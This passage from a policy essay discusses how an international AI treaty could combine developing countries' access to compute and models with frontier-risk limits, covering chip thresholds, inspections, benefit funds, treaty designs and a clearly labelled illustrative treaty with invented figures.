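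Developing countries would therefore want the treaty to specify how the limits could loosen. There is little precedent for this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed weapons and environmental treaties and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends setting up an organisation at the start and giving it a fixed period to work out when developers could safely do more.

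### Technology transfer and security

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. A treaty can do both only if it specifies which technology will be shared. Every party could receive test methods, datasets, small models and help running a data centre. Frontier weights and training methods would have to be excluded, because anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards.

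Dennis and colleagues discuss "structured access" as a partial substitute for transfer. The developer keeps the model on its own machines, and users connect to it remotely, with limits on how far they can modify it. A university in Accra could then do research with a frontier model, but it would learn little about building one, and the supplier could end the arrangement without warning. A treaty that replaced transfer with structured access would therefore need to protect recipients. For example, it could require governments to give twelve months' notice before cutting off access for public services abroad. In an emergency, a government could suspend a model immediately, but only for 30 days, and it would have to let the company supply a safer one in the meantime.

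Jointly owned research would avoid some disputes with companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes an international safety project and suggests that member states could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This would open up the project's own inventions, but not anything that OpenAI or DeepSeek already owned.

### Spreading chips and counting them

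The strictest treaty text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. The draft would require states to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to inspection. It would also bar states from spreading their chips over more sites than a new international agency could monitor, and the agency could order states to consolidate them.

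A regional pool of 1,000 H100s would be about 60 times over that limit, but it could still operate in one declared building. If each of its ten members kept 100 chips at home instead, inspectors would have ten buildings to visit, and the agency could tell the members to consolidate the chips. Pooled chips would therefore be easier to inspect than nationally owned ones.

How concerning a pool is depends on where the treaty sets its threshold. Drafters usually measure training runs by the number of arithmetic operations. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. Stauffacher would start binding rules at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and only for systems well beyond the previous state of the art. An H100 chip can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second, and the table assumes that developers achieve 40% of that in practice.

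| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (one member's share) | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 (a regional pool) | 1 month | 8 years |
| 38,000 (the size of India's public pool) | 18 hours | 11 weeks |

India's real times would be much longer, because its pool mixes chips from several suppliers. A regional pool could break the draft treaty's limit in a month, but it could not realistically reach Stauffacher's. It could still run a dangerous model that somebody else had trained, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A treaty would therefore need some rules on what such pools run.

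Combining access rights and frontier-risk rules in one treaty would be much easier if chips could report how they were used. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model are not yet good enough for a treaty. If they were, governments would have less reason to control who holds the chips, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which also warns that a global system for controlling compute could be abused. Developing countries have an interest in this research, because suppliers would have fewer excuses to refuse them chips if suppliers could verify how the chips were used.

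### Sovereignty and inspection

Until such chips exist, verification depends on people. In many of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a state declares how it is using its chips and then gives outsiders enough access to confirm the declaration.

Companies may resist inspections as strongly as governments do. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recounts that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors could check randomly chosen chips for tampering. He also points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its inspection model.

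India would object to who orders the inspections. With a high threshold, inspectors would go to California and Hangzhou long before Bengaluru. But under the draft treaty, a 15-member council approves surprise inspections, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have reserved seats on it. China would always have a vote, while India would have to win an election every two years. India has no permanent seat on the Security Council and would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement again.

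Access rights and frontier-risk rules also conflict over how quickly a state should be able to leave the treaty. Finke suggests four months' notice, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time and members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up. A ministry could not move its health records to another supplier in four months. The treaty could let a state leave the limits on frontier AI quickly but require it to keep its supply commitments for another two years.

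### Access in return for safety duties

Several proposals try to settle these conflicts by giving states access to AI if they accept safety duties. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) took the idea from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to share peaceful nuclear technology. Dennis and colleagues describe this kind of bargain as a US-led alliance whose members would develop AI safely, share its benefits and keep high-risk models away from non-members. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government could persuade other states to sign by offering them money or monitored access to private frontier models.

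Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" has the clearest mechanism. A state could buy the best chips in large quantities if a new international AI agency verified that it was following the agency's safety rules and tracking its advanced chips. Otherwise, the agency's members would stop selling to it until it complied. The threat would become serious once the state's existing chips were out of date. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China.

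Other proposals put more pressure on states that don't join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) reviews such ideas, including one in which states with a safety certificate must restrict trade in AI products with states that lack one. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an American institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, proposes an agreement that would offer members supervised compute, technical support and help with monitoring costs. Non-members would face import bans on their AI services, a cut-off of chip supplies and, if they pursued prohibited projects, sabotage.

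Stauffacher relies much more on the benefits. He would combine binding rules on extreme risks with regional compute, help adapting open models, and public funding for models that anyone can use. He wants both the rules and the benefits in one negotiation, and he cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning that access must be "real, funded, and early".

### What could go wrong with the trade

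Conditional access can become coercion. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could introduce new export controls and then offer to relax them in exchange for a signature, so that the recipient would be signing to regain access it already had. This is plausible. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that a US rule due to take effect in May 2025 would have divided the world into three groups with different access to advanced chips, although the Trump administration planned to replace it. A more recent commentary from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes access to compute through Pax Silica as conditional on political alignment. A treaty could reduce the danger by guaranteeing the access each country had when talks began and by letting an independent body decide who had complied.

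The promises may also be weak. Dennis and colleagues found that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) found that poorer countries had gained little from similar promises about genetic resources and outer space. Recipients can also pass safety laws in the first year and then wait a long time for the money. They could insist that their duties start only after the first payment and lapse if the payments stop.

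People worried about frontier AI mainly object that sharing AI would increase the danger. More people would be able to misuse powerful systems, and more companies would compete at the frontier, where each might cut back on testing to keep up. Help could also encourage a state to stay in the race when it would otherwise have given up. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could reduce these risks by checking whether customers are running large training jobs. Giving cash is safer still, because a government can spend it on other needs, such as teachers and power lines.

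The benefits may also be too small to change anyone's behaviour. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's free Llama models, and a government has little reason to change its laws in exchange for something its citizens can already get. Wealthier countries can negotiate directly with the United States. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking it in compute. A treaty would have to offer the Gulf states more than they could get from such deals.

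This objection is strongest for countries that could plausibly build frontier AI themselves. Kenya gives up almost nothing by accepting limits on training runs it cannot afford, so a modest fund might be enough. India would be giving up a national ambition and would want much more in return. A deal meant to secure restraint should therefore concentrate its benefits on India, Brazil and the Gulf states, but a fund designed to reduce poverty would give them the least.

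### Three designs

Drafters could put access rights and frontier-risk rules in one treaty. Stauffacher proposes a single bargain, and NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a framework with annexes on risks, benefits and compatible rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, also calls for a UN-centred system that covers both safety and inclusion. Under a single treaty, no country could take the compute and ignore the safety rules, or the reverse. But a dispute over one part, such as model weights, could delay another, such as funding for teachers.

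A framework convention would put access rights in one protocol and frontier-risk rules in another. Villalobos and Maas examine this kind of treaty for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. According to a policy brief from GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, the Council of Europe's negotiators also preferred general principles, partly because they feared that detailed rules would soon become outdated and deter potential signatories. However, recipients could join only the access protocol, and the major AI states only the one on risk. To prevent this, the convention could require every party to join both, or delay each protocol until the other was ready to take effect.

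The third design has two separate agreements. The United States and China would limit frontier AI between themselves, perhaps with the countries that make chips, while developing countries and willing donors would sign a treaty on access. To link the two, members of the frontier agreement would pay into a fund that developing countries could draw on if they reported incidents and registered large data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also start with a coalition led by the United States and China, though they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

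The times in the table are rough estimates. Negotiators of the UN tax convention allowed about three years to turn agreed terms of reference into final texts, while the START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks.

| Design | Who would probably join | What opponents could block | Time until the first binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One package | Most developing countries and much of Europe, but the United States and China only if both badly wanted limits | Everything, over a single clause | 5 to 10 years |
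| Framework convention with protocols | Nearly all states for the framework, fewer for each protocol | Either protocol | 2 to 4 years for the framework, then 2 to 5 for the protocols |
| Two agreements linked by a fund | The two major AI states in one, developing countries and donors in the other | The fund's money, or the frontier agreement if either power refused | 2 to 4 years for access, and under a year for frontier limits if both powers wanted them |

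Linked protocols would protect developing countries best, because donors could not get the frontier rules without paying for access. Two separate agreements would be the easiest to start, since countries could conclude the access treaty without waiting for the United States and China. But developing countries would then have little say over the frontier rules, and the fund would be their only leverage over the states that wrote them.

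### An illustrative treaty

The following treaty is an illustration with invented terms and figures, and no government has proposed it. It assumes a future American government willing to sign, since the present one rejects global governance of AI.

1. **Scope.** Testing duties apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or whose model reaches an agreed level of dangerous capability.
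2. **Testing.** These developers give independent testers access 60 days before release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Inspectors may visit the data centres they use.
3. **Open models.** Anyone may publish a model below the threshold. A model above it must pass the tests first.
4. **Registration.** Every party registers clusters of more than 1,000 advanced chips and names an office for emergencies.
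5. **Fund.** Listed states pay $1 billion a year, which 100 poorer countries share equally. Contributors and recipients each hold half the votes.
6. **Supply.** Parties license chip exports to registered data centres in other member states, and give twelve months' notice before cutting off public services, except in an emergency.
7. **Entry into force.** The treaty needs 40 ratifications, including those of the United States and China.

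The first article applies if a model meets either of its two tests. Developers can use the number of operations to know before training starts that the rules will apply. The capability test covers powerful models built with less computing power, which Stauffacher's version could miss because it requires both tests to be met. Limiting the duties to these developers also makes clear that they are responsible. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns that broad cooperation on safety must not weaken the accountability of leading developers and their governments.

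| State | Would owe | Would receive |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $400 million a year; a law on testing; access for inspectors; chip licences and notice of cut-offs | The same duties for Chinese developers; a register of large clusters abroad; early warnings |
| India | $10 million a year; registration of its large clusters; testing if an Indian developer crosses the threshold | Licences for chips; notice of cut-offs; test results for foreign models; a vote in the fund |
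| Kenya | An emergency office; incident reports; registration of any large cluster | $10 million a year; emergency help; test results; notice of cut-offs; a vote in the fund |

China would pay $300 million a year and other rich states would pay the remaining $290 million. Kenya could spend about $2.6 million of its $10 million on renting 100 chips for a year, at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, and the rest on testers, data and training. It would probably need some of the money to carry out its own duties. Okolo and Raji report that critics of a 2023 Kenyan bill on AI and robotics said it lacked effective ways to enforce its rules.

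The United States, India and Kenya could all accept these terms. Kenya would gain the most while giving up the least. The United States would get a check on its main rival for less than the cost of one large data centre. India would get a more secure chip supply, and would open its register but not its laboratories.

### Lowering the threshold

Suppose the negotiators changed only the training threshold, lowering it from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. Leading American and Chinese companies would notice little difference, because the rules already covered them. Kenya would probably stay in the treaty too. A regional pool it shared might need inspections, but the $10 million would still arrive.

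India would probably reject these terms. A start-up in Bengaluru that used 1,000 chips for a month could now exceed the threshold. It would have to wait 60 days before releasing its model and let foreign inspectors into the data centre, while India paid $10 million a year towards the system. The right that Jaishankar asserts for each nation to build its own models would then mean very little.

The United States might then lose interest as well. It would be paying $400 million partly to know where large clusters were, and India's tens of thousands of chips would be missing from the register just as India began selling time on them worldwide. A lower threshold would have covered more small developers but left a large pool of compute unregistered.

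India would therefore care as much about who could change the threshold as about where it was set. In the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the head of the agency could change the threshold immediately for thirty days if delay posed a security risk, and the council could then keep the change by a simple majority. India could accept this temporary power but insist that a permanent change win separate majorities of contributors and recipients, just as the ozone treaty requires majorities of both industrialised and developing countries.
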